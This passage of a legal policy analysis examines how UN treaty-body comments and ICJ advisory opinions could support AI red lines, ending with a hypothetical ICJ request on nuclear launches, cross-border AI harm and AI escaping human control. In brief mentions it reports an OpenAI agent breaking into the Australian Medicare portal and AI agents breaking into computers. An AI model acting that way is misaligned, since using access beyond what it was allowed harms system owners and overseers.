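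Most of the committee's remedies are procedural. States should assess the effect on human rights before they use facial recognition, let researchers inspect the code of profiling systems, and have independent bodies monitor those systems. The prohibitions in paragraphs 62 and 67 depend on the assessed risk. Under paragraph 62, states should "take measures to avoid the use of such a technology" if an assessment finds a high risk of discrimination. Under paragraph 67, companies "should not sell or deploy" a profiling system if the risk is too high or cannot be reduced.

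The committee took a different approach to DNA tests that claim to show a person's ethnicity or nationality, condemning their use for profiling outright and citing a scientific consensus that DNA has no direct link to either. A type of tool that cannot do what its makers claim is easy to reject entirely. Facial recognition can become more accurate, so a permanent ban on it needs a justification other than its mistakes, such as privacy.

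### Science and precaution

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights addressed AI more generally in its own General Comment 25, published in 2020, on the right to take part in and benefit from science. It wrote in paragraph 74 that new technologies "need global regulations in order to be effectively managed", and in paragraph 75 it asked states to require companies, especially large technology companies, to exercise human rights due diligence. It also named AI-based autonomous weapons among the gravest risks from science and technology, and said that states should promote multilateral agreements to prevent or reduce such risks.

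Paragraph 56, on precaution, is the most useful passage for AI red lines. Under it, uncertainty is no reason to delay action when a policy or activity may cause "unacceptable harm", which includes harm that threatens human life or health and harm that is "serious and effectively irreversible". Campaigners could fit most fears about advanced AI into those categories.

However, the same treaty protects the freedom of scientific research. The committee acknowledged in paragraph 57 that applying precaution to research itself is controversial, and that states may restrict research only under Article 4 of the treaty. That article requires restrictions to have a basis in law, be compatible with the nature of the right, and serve only the general welfare in a democratic society. The comment could support a government's ban on releasing a dangerous system as well as a laboratory's challenge to a ban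 on studying one.

Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann argue in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that the comment's impact depends on its legitimacy, because the comment is not binding. This dependence is a particular problem where the committee went beyond a short treaty article from 1966.

### New texts in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the committees worked on comments about subjects other than AI, such as freedom of association. The economic and social rights committee could have discussed AI in General Comment 27, on the environmental side of sustainable development, which it adopted in November 2025. Surasky (2025), in *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, criticises the text for omitting all digital technology, including AI. The omission is odd, since the committee promised in 2020 to "constantly monitor" how new technologies affect these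 rights.

The same committee is now preparing a comment on armed conflict, where it could naturally discuss automated targeting. It accepted submissions until 15 May 2026 and plans to consult again once it has a draft, but only "subject to the availability of resources", according to NORRAG's *Call for inputs* (2026). The disability rights committee has asked for views on a draft about political participation (The Advocates for Human Rights' *Call for Inputs*). None of these texts is specifically about AI, though the subject could come up in any of them.

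The UN's most direct recent guidance came from Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, his report of 18 June 2026 sets out states' human rights obligations throughout the life of an AI system and centres on due diligence. But Türk does not sit on a treaty committee, so a court would have less reason to defer to his interpretation of a treaty than to a committee's.

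### Great weight, up to a point

In *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), the International Court of Justice ruled on the Democratic Republic of the Congo's detention and expulsion of a Guinean businessman. The judges wrote in paragraph 66 that they were "in no way obliged" to follow the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but thought they should "ascribe great weight" to it because states had set up this independent body specifically to supervise the treaty. They also wanted the law to be clear and consistent for individuals and governments.

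Lawyers often quote the phrase "great weight" without mentioning that it made little difference to the ruling. The judges had already interpreted the rules on expelling foreigners themselves, and they cited the committee's decisions and one of its general comments as confirmation. Because the two interpretations agreed, the judges did not have to choose between them.

In June 2017 the United Arab Emirates barred Qataris from entering the country, among other measures (Ulfstein 2022, *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates*). Qatar sued under the convention on racial discrimination, which prohibits discrimination based on "national or ethnic origin". The case depended on whether "national origin" includes a person's current nationality. In a 2004 recommendation, the convention's committee had said that treating people differently because of their citizenship can be discrimination if it is disproportionate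 or has no legitimate aim. Qatar also complained to the committee, which accepted that it had jurisdiction (Stanculescu, *Nationality vs. National Origin*).

The ICJ disagreed with the committee and dismissed the case by 11 votes to six. In its *Judgment of 4 February 2021* (International Court of Justice, 2021), the court said it had carefully considered the committee's position but had reached its conclusion through the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties. It looked at the words, their context, the convention's purpose and the drafting history, and decided that "national origin" does not cover current nationality. Three judges wrote dissenting opinions (International Court of Justice press release, 2021).

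The two judgments are compatible. A committee's view carries weight when it develops what the treaty plainly covers, and much less when the judges think it conflicts with the text. The difference could matter for AI at borders, for example if an immigration service uses software that gives every traveller with a certain passport a higher risk score. The committee could treat this as racial discrimination, but under the Court's interpretation the convention would not apply unless the passport served as a cover for race or ethnic origin.

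### Objections from governments

When the Human Rights Committee published General Comment 36, its chair, Yuval Shany, called it a "rich and authoritative statement" of states' obligations (IDPC's *UN Human Rights Committee publishes new general comment* (2018)). The United States had already said in its 2017 comments on the draft that it did not accept the committee's views as authoritative, that the covenant does not apply outside a state's territory, and that humanitarian law governs killing in war.

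The argument about territory is the weakest, because the ICJ held in 2004 that the covenant can apply to what a state does abroad. But the committee went further than the Court in paragraph 63, which extended protection to people abroad when a state's activities affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". In paragraph 22 it asked states to control companies on their territory whose activities have such effects. Some other governments also thought this went too far, and the European Court of Human Rights later rejected a broad test of this kind for climate change. If the committee is right, the United States owes a duty to people in Australia whose lives an American AI system foreseeably endangers.

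National courts' use of the committees' findings also varies between countries and even between courts. According to *Giving due consideration*, a study of how judges use these findings, the legal basis of any duty to consider them is contested, but some judges discuss them anyway.

### Compared with an advisory opinion

Once work has begun, a general comment can take longer than an advisory opinion. The committee on racial discrimination took three years from first discussing a comment to adopting it, while the ICJ answered the request for an opinion on climate change in 28 months. That 28 months excludes the time sponsors spent finding votes in the General Assembly. An AI campaign seeking a general comment would only have to persuade a majority of one committee, often no more than ten people.

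Anyone can contribute to a general comment, including AI companies and safety groups. The children's committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries. Governments take much less interest in general comments than in advisory opinions. Völkerrechtsblog's *Guidance at a critical moment* reports that only ten states commented on the racial profiling draft, compared with the 91 written statements that the ICJ received on climate change. It adds that the final text often does not show what the contributors said. A court usually sets out the main arguments and explains why it rejects some of them.

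Committees can be more precise than a court about what officials should do. The recommendation on profiling has 12 paragraphs of advice on AI alone, whereas a court answers the question it received. But committees often mix legal duties with good ideas and leave readers to separate them. An ICJ opinion has more authority on what the law is, and after the Qatar case a government can cite the Court against a committee. Committees do have the practical advantage of regularly questioning governments about how they apply each treaty, and the profiling recommendation asks states to report cases of racial discrimination involving AI.

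Each comment also interprets a treaty that binds only its parties, and the two leading AI countries have joined different ones.

| Treaty | Text relevant to AI | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | General Comment 36, right to life | Party | Signed only |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | General Comment 25, science | Signed only | Party |
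| Convention on racial discrimination | General Recommendation 36, profiling | Party | Party |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | General Comment 25, digital environment | Signed only | Party |

### Red lines that a human rights treaty can support

Human rights treaties are most useful for red lines on how governments and companies treat people. Mass surveillance interferes with privacy, and social scoring can deny people work or public services without a fair reason. A committee could call for a ban on either without predicting what future AI will be able to do. For autonomous weapons, the treaties would help most with policing, where humanitarian law does not apply.

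The general comments also offer support for two red lines on weapons of mass destruction. Under paragraph 66 of General Comment 36, states must take all necessary measures to stop these weapons from spreading, including "measures to prevent their acquisition by non-State actors". If an AI model would give a terrorist real help in making a biological weapon, it would be hard for a government to meet this duty while letting a company release the model without safeguards. The United States is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the comment interprets, so the argument applies to American developers too. Experts still dispute how much help the models give.

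The same paragraph requires "adequate measures of protection against accidental use". A government might reject the committee's view that all use of nuclear weapons is unlawful and still accept that it must prevent a launch by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty judged it a false alarm. A state that gave launch authority to software would remove that human check.

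A ban on self-replicating AI has less support, because these treaties protect people from harm and do not regulate machines themselves. A committee would have to show how a system's ability to copy itself endangers someone's life or health. The risk of extinction could support a duty to regulate, but a total ban would also have to satisfy the rules on restricting research. A committee could more easily call for a ban on releasing such systems than on studying them in a secure laboratory.

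## What an opinion changes after it is delivered

An advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) does not bind states, but a state that acts against a correct opinion still violates the treaty or customary law that the judges interpreted. UK Human Rights Blog (2025) adds that an opinion may carry great weight and "moral authority".

That description slightly understates an opinion's effect, because judges follow earlier opinions. The ICJ seldom abandons its own interpretations, and in 2025 it relied on its nuclear weapons opinion when it explained the duty to prevent environmental harm. A government that rejects an interpretation should therefore expect to face it again in court if another state manages to sue. But if an opinion leaves a point open, it gives later judges no interpretation of that point to follow.

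### Nuclear weapons after 1996

In December 1996 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by Malaysia, that underlined the Court's unanimous finding on disarmament and called for talks on a nuclear weapons convention to begin the next year. The Assembly has repeated the call in annual resolutions, but the United States, Britain and France have voted against them, and the nuclear powers have never begun the talks.

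The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, tried to enforce the finding. In April 2014 it filed claims at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, so only those cases went ahead. Britain belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains the duty to negotiate. India and Pakistan do not, so the Marshall Islands argued, citing the 1996 opinion, that the same duty existed in customary law.

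In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases because it found that no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. It held that a dispute exists only if the state being sued knew, or could not have been unaware, that the other state opposed its position. The Marshall Islands had criticised the nuclear-armed states at a conference in Mexico ten weeks before filing, but had not explained what Britain, India or Pakistan was doing wrong. The vote was nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases. The President's casting vote broke an eight-to-eight tie in the British case.

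Several dissenting judges thought the majority had invented a formal requirement, and they had a point, since the two sides plainly disagreed by the time they were in court. A diplomatic letter sent before the claim might have satisfied the requirement. But the Marshall Islands could not easily correct the mistake and sue Britain again, because in 2017 Britain changed its declaration to exclude claims about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also accept the Court's jurisdiction.

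The 1996 opinion gave the Marshall Islands a legal argument that the Court never considered on its merits. Any state that hopes to sue over AI after an advisory opinion should first tell the other government, in writing, which obligation it is breaking and how.

A Scottish court did consider the opinion but gave it little weight. In 1999 three protesters boarded a barge used for research on Britain's Trident nuclear submarines and threw its equipment into a loch. They relied on the ICJ's opinion to argue that Trident was illegal, and the trial judge told the jury to acquit them. In 2001 Scotland's High Court rejected that reasoning, though the acquittals stood. It held that humanitarian law regulates armed conflict and does not make it illegal to deploy a deterrent in peacetime. It also held that a government's breach of international law would not entitle citizens to damage property.

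The opinion had more influence on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017. The treaty's preamble repeats the Court's wording on the duty to negotiate disarmament almost exactly. It also states that *any* use of nuclear weapons would be contrary to humanitarian law, which removes the doubt the Court left about self-defence. The immediate push came from conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, so the opinion was at most one cause among several. The treaty took effect in 2021 and binds only the states that have joined it.

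The nuclear-armed states still rely on deterrence, and at least one has used the opinion to defend it. Britain's 2006 white paper on replacing its Trident submarines stated that the Court had rejected the argument that using nuclear weapons would necessarily be unlawful. This reading was generous, because the Court had said it could not decide, but it was easy to make. A government with an autonomous weapon would use any gap in an opinion on AI the same way.

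### The Assembly's vote on the climate opinion

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to eight, with 28 abstentions, to welcome the climate opinion in resolution 80/263. China voted in favour, and IISD names the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. The United States had tried to have the text withdrawn, according to Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change*.

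In the resolution, the UN General Assembly described the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and called on all states to comply with their obligations "as identified by the Court". It also repeated the findings that high emitters had most wanted to avoid, including that a state in breach may owe compensation and that the climate treaties do not generally exclude other law.

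The Assembly strengthened the opinion on one point. In the passage that Judge Tomka criticised, the Court had said only that a state would not necessarily cease to exist if it lost its territory. The Assembly affirmed "the continuity of statehood in the face of sea level rise". The vote is evidence of what states accept, which counts in customary law, but it does not supply the missing reasoning.

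The follow-up is weaker. The Secretary-General is to report on ways to advance compliance during the session that opens in September 2027, and the Assembly will return to the subject in the following session. In the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis*, Vishal Prasad, who directs the student group behind the original campaign, expects the report to assess compliance with the opinion. The resolution's text doesn't support that expectation, because it requires the report to avoid "implying any determination of responsibility". Climate Rights International's *UN* (2026) criticised the resolution for this restriction on the day of the vote.

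Winning broad support required this compromise. Shetye, Campos and Schnakenberg, who work for a youth climate campaign, count eleven rounds of informal consultations before the vote. The sponsors of an AI opinion would probably face the same choice between a resolution most governments can support and one that names the governments not complying.

### What national courts took from it

ThePrint reports that the day after the ICJ delivered its climate opinion, a wind farm's lawyers gave copies to the seven judges of Ireland's Supreme Court. Courts in several countries have since cited the opinion, but it has rarely decided a case by itself.

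Bonaire is a Dutch island of about 26,000 people off the coast of Venezuela. On 28 January 2026, The Hague District Court found in *Greenpeace Netherlands versus The State of the Netherlands* that the state had violated the islanders' right to private and family life. The court also found that the state had discriminated against them by protecting them later and less systematically than people in the European part of the country.

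The court quoted two paragraphs of the ICJ's opinion as relevant to all the UN climate rules it had to interpret. Under one of them, paragraph 208, a state with a duty to adopt climate policies must adopt policies capable of achieving the required goal, so a mere formality is not enough. This standard was difficult for the Dutch government because its own environmental planning agency had put the chance of meeting the national 2030 target at less than five per cent.

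The ruling rests mainly on the European Convention on Human Rights and a 2024 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights against Switzerland, so Greenpeace might well have won without the ICJ. The Dutch court also used the opinion selectively. De Jong and van Asselt point out in Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) that the ICJ had explained when decisions of the climate treaties' conferences are binding. The Dutch court did not discuss that reasoning, and treated a non-binding conference plan as if it had set a target for the Netherlands. The court gave the government 18 months to change its rules but did not set a new emissions target, and the case has gone to appeal.

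*Mexico.* A Zapotec community representative from Oaxaca complained that the authorities had failed to stop illegal building in a national park and a nearby reserve. A district judge rejected the claim because the complainant had not shown a specific injury. The Supreme Court took up the case. The published draft of its judgment, Suprema Corte de Justicia de la Nación's *Amparo en Revisión 450/2025* (2026), quotes at length the ICJ's finding that a healthy environment is a precondition for other human rights.

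Mexico's constitution already protects the right to a healthy environment, so the ICJ's opinion supported a conclusion that Mexican judges could have reached without it. The judges also cited the climate opinion of the Inter-American Court, which claims more authority over them than the ICJ does. On 24 February 2026, according to IGSD, the Supreme Court sent the case back for retrial without deciding whether the authorities had broken the law.

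The opinion made a clearer difference in France, in a case against the oil company TotalEnergies. A 2017 law requires large companies to publish a plan for preventing serious harm to human rights and the environment. Total argued that the law did not cover global warming, which no company can stop alone, and that the Paris Agreement binds states rather than companies. In June 2026 a Paris court rejected both arguments.

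Cornerstone Barristers' *How the Climate Change Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2026) explains that the judges in the Total case relied heavily on the ICJ's advisory opinion when they decided that "environment" in the French law includes the climate. They relied on other sources, including OECD guidelines, to decide that Total must also count emissions from customers who burn its fuel. Total has six months to add those emissions to its plan, but the court declined to say what the company must do about them.

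The opinion had the least effect in a Canadian case, although the judge wrote warmly about it. Two houses of the Wet'suwet'en, an Indigenous people in British Columbia, argued that federal climate policy violated their constitutional rights. In September 2025 the Federal Court noted that the opinion was not binding in Canada but could influence how judges interpret Canadian law. It then struck out the claim as too broad because the claim affected nearly 1,900 statutory provisions. The claimants may file a narrower version, and the court left open a claim based on customary international law.

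Neither Cornerstone Barristers nor IGSD lists a ruling that rejects the ICJ's reasoning. But both were looking for decisions that cite the recent opinions, so their lists would omit any case in which the judge ignored those opinions. The lists therefore illustrate how judges use an opinion without measuring how often they do.

The International Law Commission has also drawn on the opinion, sometimes circularly. Papadaki notes that the Commission cites the Court for the principle that judges should interpret rules harmoniously, which the Court had taken from the Commission's own earlier work. A future court could cite both bodies as if they had reached this principle independently.

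### Mauritius, the Maldives and a settled question

A maritime boundary case provides the strongest support for the view that an advisory opinion has legal effects. Britain separated the Chagos Archipelago from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. In February 2019 the ICJ advised that this separation was unlawful and that Britain had to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. Britain replied that the opinion was not binding.

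Mauritius then asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to draw its boundary with the Maldives, which lie north of the Chagos islands. A special chamber heard the case. The Maldives objected that Britain also claimed the islands and was not taking part. International courts will not decide a case if they would first have to rule on the rights of an absent state.

In January 2021 the chamber rejected the objection in four steps:

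1. It accepted that the ICJ's opinion was not binding.
2. It distinguished binding force from legal effect, and held that the ICJ's findings in an opinion carry no less weight than those in a judgment, because the judges reach them with the same rigour.
3. It inferred from those findings that the islands belonged to Mauritius.
4. It treated Britain's continuing claim as a "mere assertion", so Britain had no rights at stake that required it to be present.

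The chamber drew the boundary in 2023. An opinion that bound nobody had thus settled a question on which a binding judgment depended.

Bernard Oxman, whom the Maldives had appointed to the chamber, dissented. The main objection to the ruling concerns Britain's consent. The ICJ had rejected Britain's challenge to the request by treating the question as one about decolonisation, not sovereignty. If the opinion also settled who owned the islands, Britain lost a sovereignty dispute it had never agreed to take to court.

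The ICJ had found that the islands were part of Mauritius, that Britain had detached them unlawfully, and that it had to leave. The chamber's conclusion follows from those findings, and it is hard to see what was left of Britain's claim after them. But the critics are right that if an opinion can decide a dispute indirectly, governments have more reason to oppose requests for one, and the Court's usual assurance that an opinion binds no one will convince fewer of them.

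The ruling would help most if an advisory opinion on AI gave a definite answer. If the ICJ advised that humanitarian law requires a person to approve each attack, a later court could treat that as settled and decide only whether a person had approved the attack in dispute. An opinion that required due diligence would settle much less, because the later court would still have to judge whether the government had been careful enough.

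### The case that powerful states ignore opinions

Sceptics have plenty of evidence that opinions change little. Israel kept its wall in the West Bank after the ICJ advised in 2004 that it was illegal. Nine months after the climate opinion, *What Impact for the ICJ's Ambitious Climate Case* (Tabak, 2026) found that concrete policy advances had been limited. Judge Nolte, who voted for that opinion, worried that it might give people false hopes about lawsuits.

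Some critics want governments to reject the opinion openly. The British think tank Policy Exchange has published a paper urging Britain to affirm that the opinion is not binding and that its climate obligations under international law go no further than the Paris Agreement, according to Law Gazette. In a foreword, the former lord chief justice Lord Burnett writes that the Court "appears to have placed the world's economy under judicial superintendence". That is an exaggeration, because the Court did not order any country to do anything.

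The usual reply is that the consequences of ignoring an opinion grow over time. Markus Gehring, a law professor at Cambridge, told The Japan Times (2025) that countries could ignore the ICJ's opinions "at their peril", and cited the Chagos Islands as an example. Britain rejected the court's opinion on the islands in 2019, and the General Assembly demanded that it leave. According to the newspaper, Britain ceded the islands in 2024.

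The example is good, but Britain did less than that. In October 2024 it announced an agreement to hand over sovereignty, and in May 2025 it signed a treaty that still needed ratification. The treaty would let Britain keep control of Diego Garcia, the island with the joint British and American military base, for at least 99 years. Even in the reply's best example, a medium-sized power took more than five years to agree to give up sovereignty, and it protected what it valued most.

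Opponents' behaviour is better evidence that opinions matter. The United States would have had little reason to lobby against a non-binding resolution about a non-binding opinion if neither had any effect. The Policy Exchange paper recommends renegotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which took years to write. Governments and their advisers evidently expect opinions to influence judges, voters and later negotiations.

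So far, advisory opinions have not made powerful governments give up anything they consider essential to their security. They have more influence on courts, smaller governments and companies that must operate under those governments' laws. An opinion on AI would probably follow the same pattern, which is a serious limitation because two powerful states host most of the leading developers.

### Where an AI opinion could take effect

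National courts could use an advisory opinion on AI without American or Chinese help, but what they could do with it would depend on each country's constitution. Judges in the Netherlands and Mexico can apply many treaty rights directly, while British judges generally cannot enforce a treaty that Parliament has not made part of national law. Monckton Chambers' *Divisional Court on justiciability of unincorporated treaties* (2026) describes a case in which American musicians' unions challenged changes to British copyright law under three treaties, and the court refused to consider whether Britain had complied with them. Someone who relied in a British court on an opinion about such a treaty would have the same problem.

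An advisory opinion would have the least influence on courts in the two leading AI countries, the United States and China. In 2004 Mexico won a binding judgment at the ICJ that required the United States to review the cases of Mexicans on death row. Four years later, in *Medellín v. Texas*, the US Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to comply because Congress had not made such judgments enforceable. An advisory opinion has even less force in an American court. Chinese courts cannot strike down national laws.

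Any parliament could turn an advisory opinion on AI into legislation. The EU, for example, could require human approval or incident reports as a condition of selling AI systems in its market. Like rules in Latin America, these requirements would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Lawmakers in the United States or China would have to regulate such models, though a US state such as California could do some of this without the federal government.

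Treaty talks depend most on the United States and China. An advisory opinion on AI could end an argument about existing law, such as whether humanitarian law already requires human control of weapons, but it could not stop the United States from blocking consensus in the talks on autonomous weapons. Other countries could take the talks to the General Assembly and write a treaty without the major powers, as they did with nuclear weapons. That treaty would bind only the countries that joined. If the opinion found that a duty already existed in customary law, however, the duty would bind the United States and China whether or not they signed anything. Either could still try to show that it had objected consistently while the rule was forming, which can exempt a state from most customary rules.

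An advisory opinion on AI could also change company policy, most directly through laws like the French one. That law covers human rights as well as the environment, so an opinion on AI surveillance could help a judge decide which risks a company has to include in its plan. But the law applies only to companies based in France with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, including their subsidiaries. It could cover a French bank or arms manufacturer that uses AI, but it would not cover OpenAI. The Total case suggests that a court might make a company identify a danger without telling the company how to address it.

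Companies can also adopt a court's standard voluntarily. A developer in California or Hangzhou could promise not to supply weapons that select targets without human approval, and customers or insurers could demand that promise. No government would have to cooperate, but the company could withdraw the promise if a large military contract depended on it.

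## An AI red-line request worked through

No government has asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) about AI, so the request below and its three questions are hypothetical. The percentages are rough estimates of what the Court would do if the UN General Assembly sent it these questions.

> 1. Would it be lawful in any circumstances for an AI system to launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision to do so?
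> 2. What obligations do states have under international law to prevent AI systems developed under their jurisdiction from causing serious harm to other states?
> 3. Does existing international law prohibit the development of AI systems that escape human control?

### A nuclear launch without a human decision

The question about nuclear launches would have to come from the General Assembly, since the specialised agencies may not ask about armaments. In its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* of 1 December 2025, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 in favour and nine against, with 44 abstentions. Some of those 118 governments would hesitate to put the matter before judges, but the sponsors could lose 40 of them and still have the 78 votes that carried the 1994 request.

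The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. No nuclear weapons state voted in favour, according to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research school. Yet several of them accept the principle of human control. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* says the United States and China have already agreed on it, and the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) mentions similar commitments by certain nuclear powers. These governments have promised human control as a matter of policy but refused to support a UN demand for it. The Court would find it hard to conclude that they regard it as a legal duty, so a customary rule specifically about AI launches is unlikely.

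The Court would almost certainly agree to answer (95 per cent), because it rejected the usual objections in 1996. It would then have to decide what "without a human decision" means. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass launch orders to its missiles if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. Suppose a president switched on a fully automatic version during a crisis. The defence ministry would say that the president had made the decision. Critics would reply that the president had made it hours earlier, without knowing about the attack that set off the system. The judges would probably rule only on the clear case, in which a machine makes the choice alone, and leave open whether authorising a launch in advance counts as a human decision.

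No treaty deals specifically with AI launches, and the Assembly's demand is not binding. The *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, from design to decommissioning. But the Secretary-General's report acknowledges that important questions about how the law applies "remain to be resolved". The judges would therefore return to their 1996 opinion, under which any use of nuclear weapons must at least be necessary and proportionate and comply with humanitarian law.

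The Court could use those requirements to answer without reopening the question of extreme self-defence. A state cannot know that a launch is proportionate to an attack if nobody has assessed the attack. The Court could say so without deciding whether a launch ordered by a person could ever be lawful. It would need few technical facts, because the argument does not depend on how often the system makes mistakes, and governments would not have to reveal how their command systems work.

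The court would most likely answer that no rule mentions AI launches but that leaving the decision to a machine would generally violate existing law (65 per cent). It is much less likely to find the practice illegal in all circumstances (20 per cent). The judges avoided an absolute finding in 1996, and a nuclear power would probably argue that an automatic system is its only means of retaliation once its leaders are dead.

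### Serious harm to other states

The Assembly is more divided on civilian AI than on military AI. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved a general text on military AI by 166 votes to five, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A year later, another committee approved a draft on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. As EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports, the United States and the European Union objected, although the draft would mainly affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. A request to the ICJ could pass with 79 votes, but the sponsors would have little room for defections. They would do best to put each question in a separate resolution, so that the nuclear question could still pass if this one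 failed.

The Court would very probably answer (95 per cent), since it has already rejected the objection that answering would amount to making law. But the draft has two flaws, which the judges might not repair. States have a customary duty to prevent "significant" environmental harm, which the International Law Commission describes as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. The sponsors use the word "serious", so their question would cover less than the existing duty. The word "developed" would also leave out a system that a company builds in one country and runs from servers in another. "Developed or operated" and "significant harm" would be safer.

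The hardest legal step would again be finding a primary obligation to which due diligence applies. The *Corfu Channel* principle requires knowledge, and the AI incidents of 2026 help the sponsors show it, because a government can no longer easily plead ignorance of the general danger. But knowing that AI agents sometimes break into computers is much less specific than knowing about a particular minefield.

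The judges would need only modest facts, and could take them from the UN's scientific panel on AI. They have relied on UN bodies before. Le Moli (2026), in *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*, notes that the climate opinion cites the World Health Organization's finding that climate change is potentially the greatest threat to global health this century. A similar finding about AI would help the sponsors, who could encourage the panel to address cross-border harm in its 2027 report.

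The Court would probably find an obligation of conduct and list some of the duties it involves, such as supervising companies and warning other countries (75 per cent). It has done this for other dangers, and judges with different views could agree on such a general answer. The Court is less likely to require governments to search for dangers they do not yet know about (35 per cent), because states have not accepted such a duty even for cyber operations.

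### Development of AI that escapes human control

The question about loss of control would be the hardest to get through the Assembly. Sponsors could not cite the 2024 resolution on military AI, because it expressly excludes the civilian domain, where companies do most of the relevant research. The Court would also have more reason to hesitate. It might think there was no law to interpret, much as the European Court of Human Rights did when it refused the Oviedo request. But the ICJ has never used its discretion to refuse a request, so it would probably answer (85 per cent).

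The Court would first have to interpret the wording, because no laboratory sets out to build a system that escapes. It would have to decide whether the question covers any system that *might* escape, which could include many ordinary agents, or only systems whose developers expect them to escape.

Treaty drafters can avoid this difficulty by setting numerical limits, which judges interpreting existing law could not do. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could apply that test to a system still in training, so the draft also sets numerical limits on training that inspectors can check. Anyone who exceeds them without permission is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence.

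They would also find very little law. As *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes, the EU's AI Act calls for mechanisms to deactivate certain systems safely, but one region's product rules do not amount to general practice. Even for military AI, the Secretary-General's report records the view that international law does not categorically prohibit AI capabilities. A ban derived from the duty to prevent harm would also depend on the disputed likelihood of an escape.

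The Court would therefore very probably find that no comprehensive prohibition exists (90 per cent). It would probably add that states must still take care to prevent harm, repeating its answer to the question about harm to other states.

### The calendar

If the Assembly adopted the questions on 1 June 2027, the sponsors would need the preceding months to find votes. The climate coalition consulted other governments for months before it tabled its draft resolution, dated 1 March 2023 in the International Court of Justice's *Request by the General Assembly for an advisory opinion of the Court*.

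| Stage | Nuclear request | Climate request | AI request at the climate pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly votes | 15 December 1994 | 29 March 2023 | 1 June 2027 |
| Written statements due | 20 June 1995 | 22 March 2024 | May 2028 |
| Comments due | 20 September 1995 | 15 August 2024 | October 2028 |
| Hearings begin | 30 October 1995 | 2 December 2024 | February 2029 |
| Court gives its opinion | 8 July 1996 | 23 July 2025 | September 2029 |

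The Court took about 19 months to answer the nuclear request and about 28 to answer the climate request. If the AI request took as long as the nuclear one, the opinion would arrive in December 2028.

The Court can move faster. In December 2024 the Assembly asked about Israel's obligations "on a priority basis and with the utmost urgency" (International Court of Justice, 2024), and it received an answer ten months later. But the requests about nuclear weapons and the right to strike were also urgent, and neither was answered quickly. The sponsors of an AI request should ask for priority but not rely on getting it.

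AI can change a great deal in 28 months. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before the Assembly voted on the climate request, and the model scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for American school students. In the days before the Court's opinion, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their newest systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

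The delay would have mattered even more if the Assembly had sent its AI questions in August 2024. At the pace of the climate opinion, the Court would answer them in December 2026. The original dossier would have predated the first widely available reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The hearings would have taken place in April 2026, two months before an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal and three months before the attack on Hugging Face. The judges would have had to ignore the best evidence, reopen the proceedings, or rely on events that no government had discussed in court.

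This delay would affect the nuclear answer least, because the need for someone to assess an attack does not depend on how capable the machine is. Most of the answer about preventing harm would also remain valid if the judges described what governments must do rather than the technology. A finding on loss of control that depended on what AI could do in 2027 might be out of date by the time the Court delivered it.

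### If the Court finds no prohibition

The sponsors of the question about loss of control would work for years to get an answer they probably do not want. A government or company that wanted to continue risky research could quote the Court's finding that no ban exists, as Britain quoted the 1996 opinion to defend Trident.

The same finding also made it easier for opponents of nuclear weapons to argue for a treaty, because the Court had confirmed that no comprehensive prohibition existed. In December 2014 Austria pledged to help "fill the legal gap" on prohibiting and eliminating these weapons. More than 120 states eventually endorsed the pledge, but negotiators didn't complete the ban treaty until 2017, 21 years after the opinion.

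An unwelcome ruling can produce a much quicker reaction. In July 1966 the ICJ dismissed a lawsuit by Ethiopia and Liberia over South Africa's rule in Namibia, without deciding whether that rule was lawful. Many newly independent states were outraged. That October the General Assembly voted 114 to two to end South Africa's mandate over the territory. The circumstances were unusual, since a large majority of states already opposed South Africa and the ruling gave them a reason to act.

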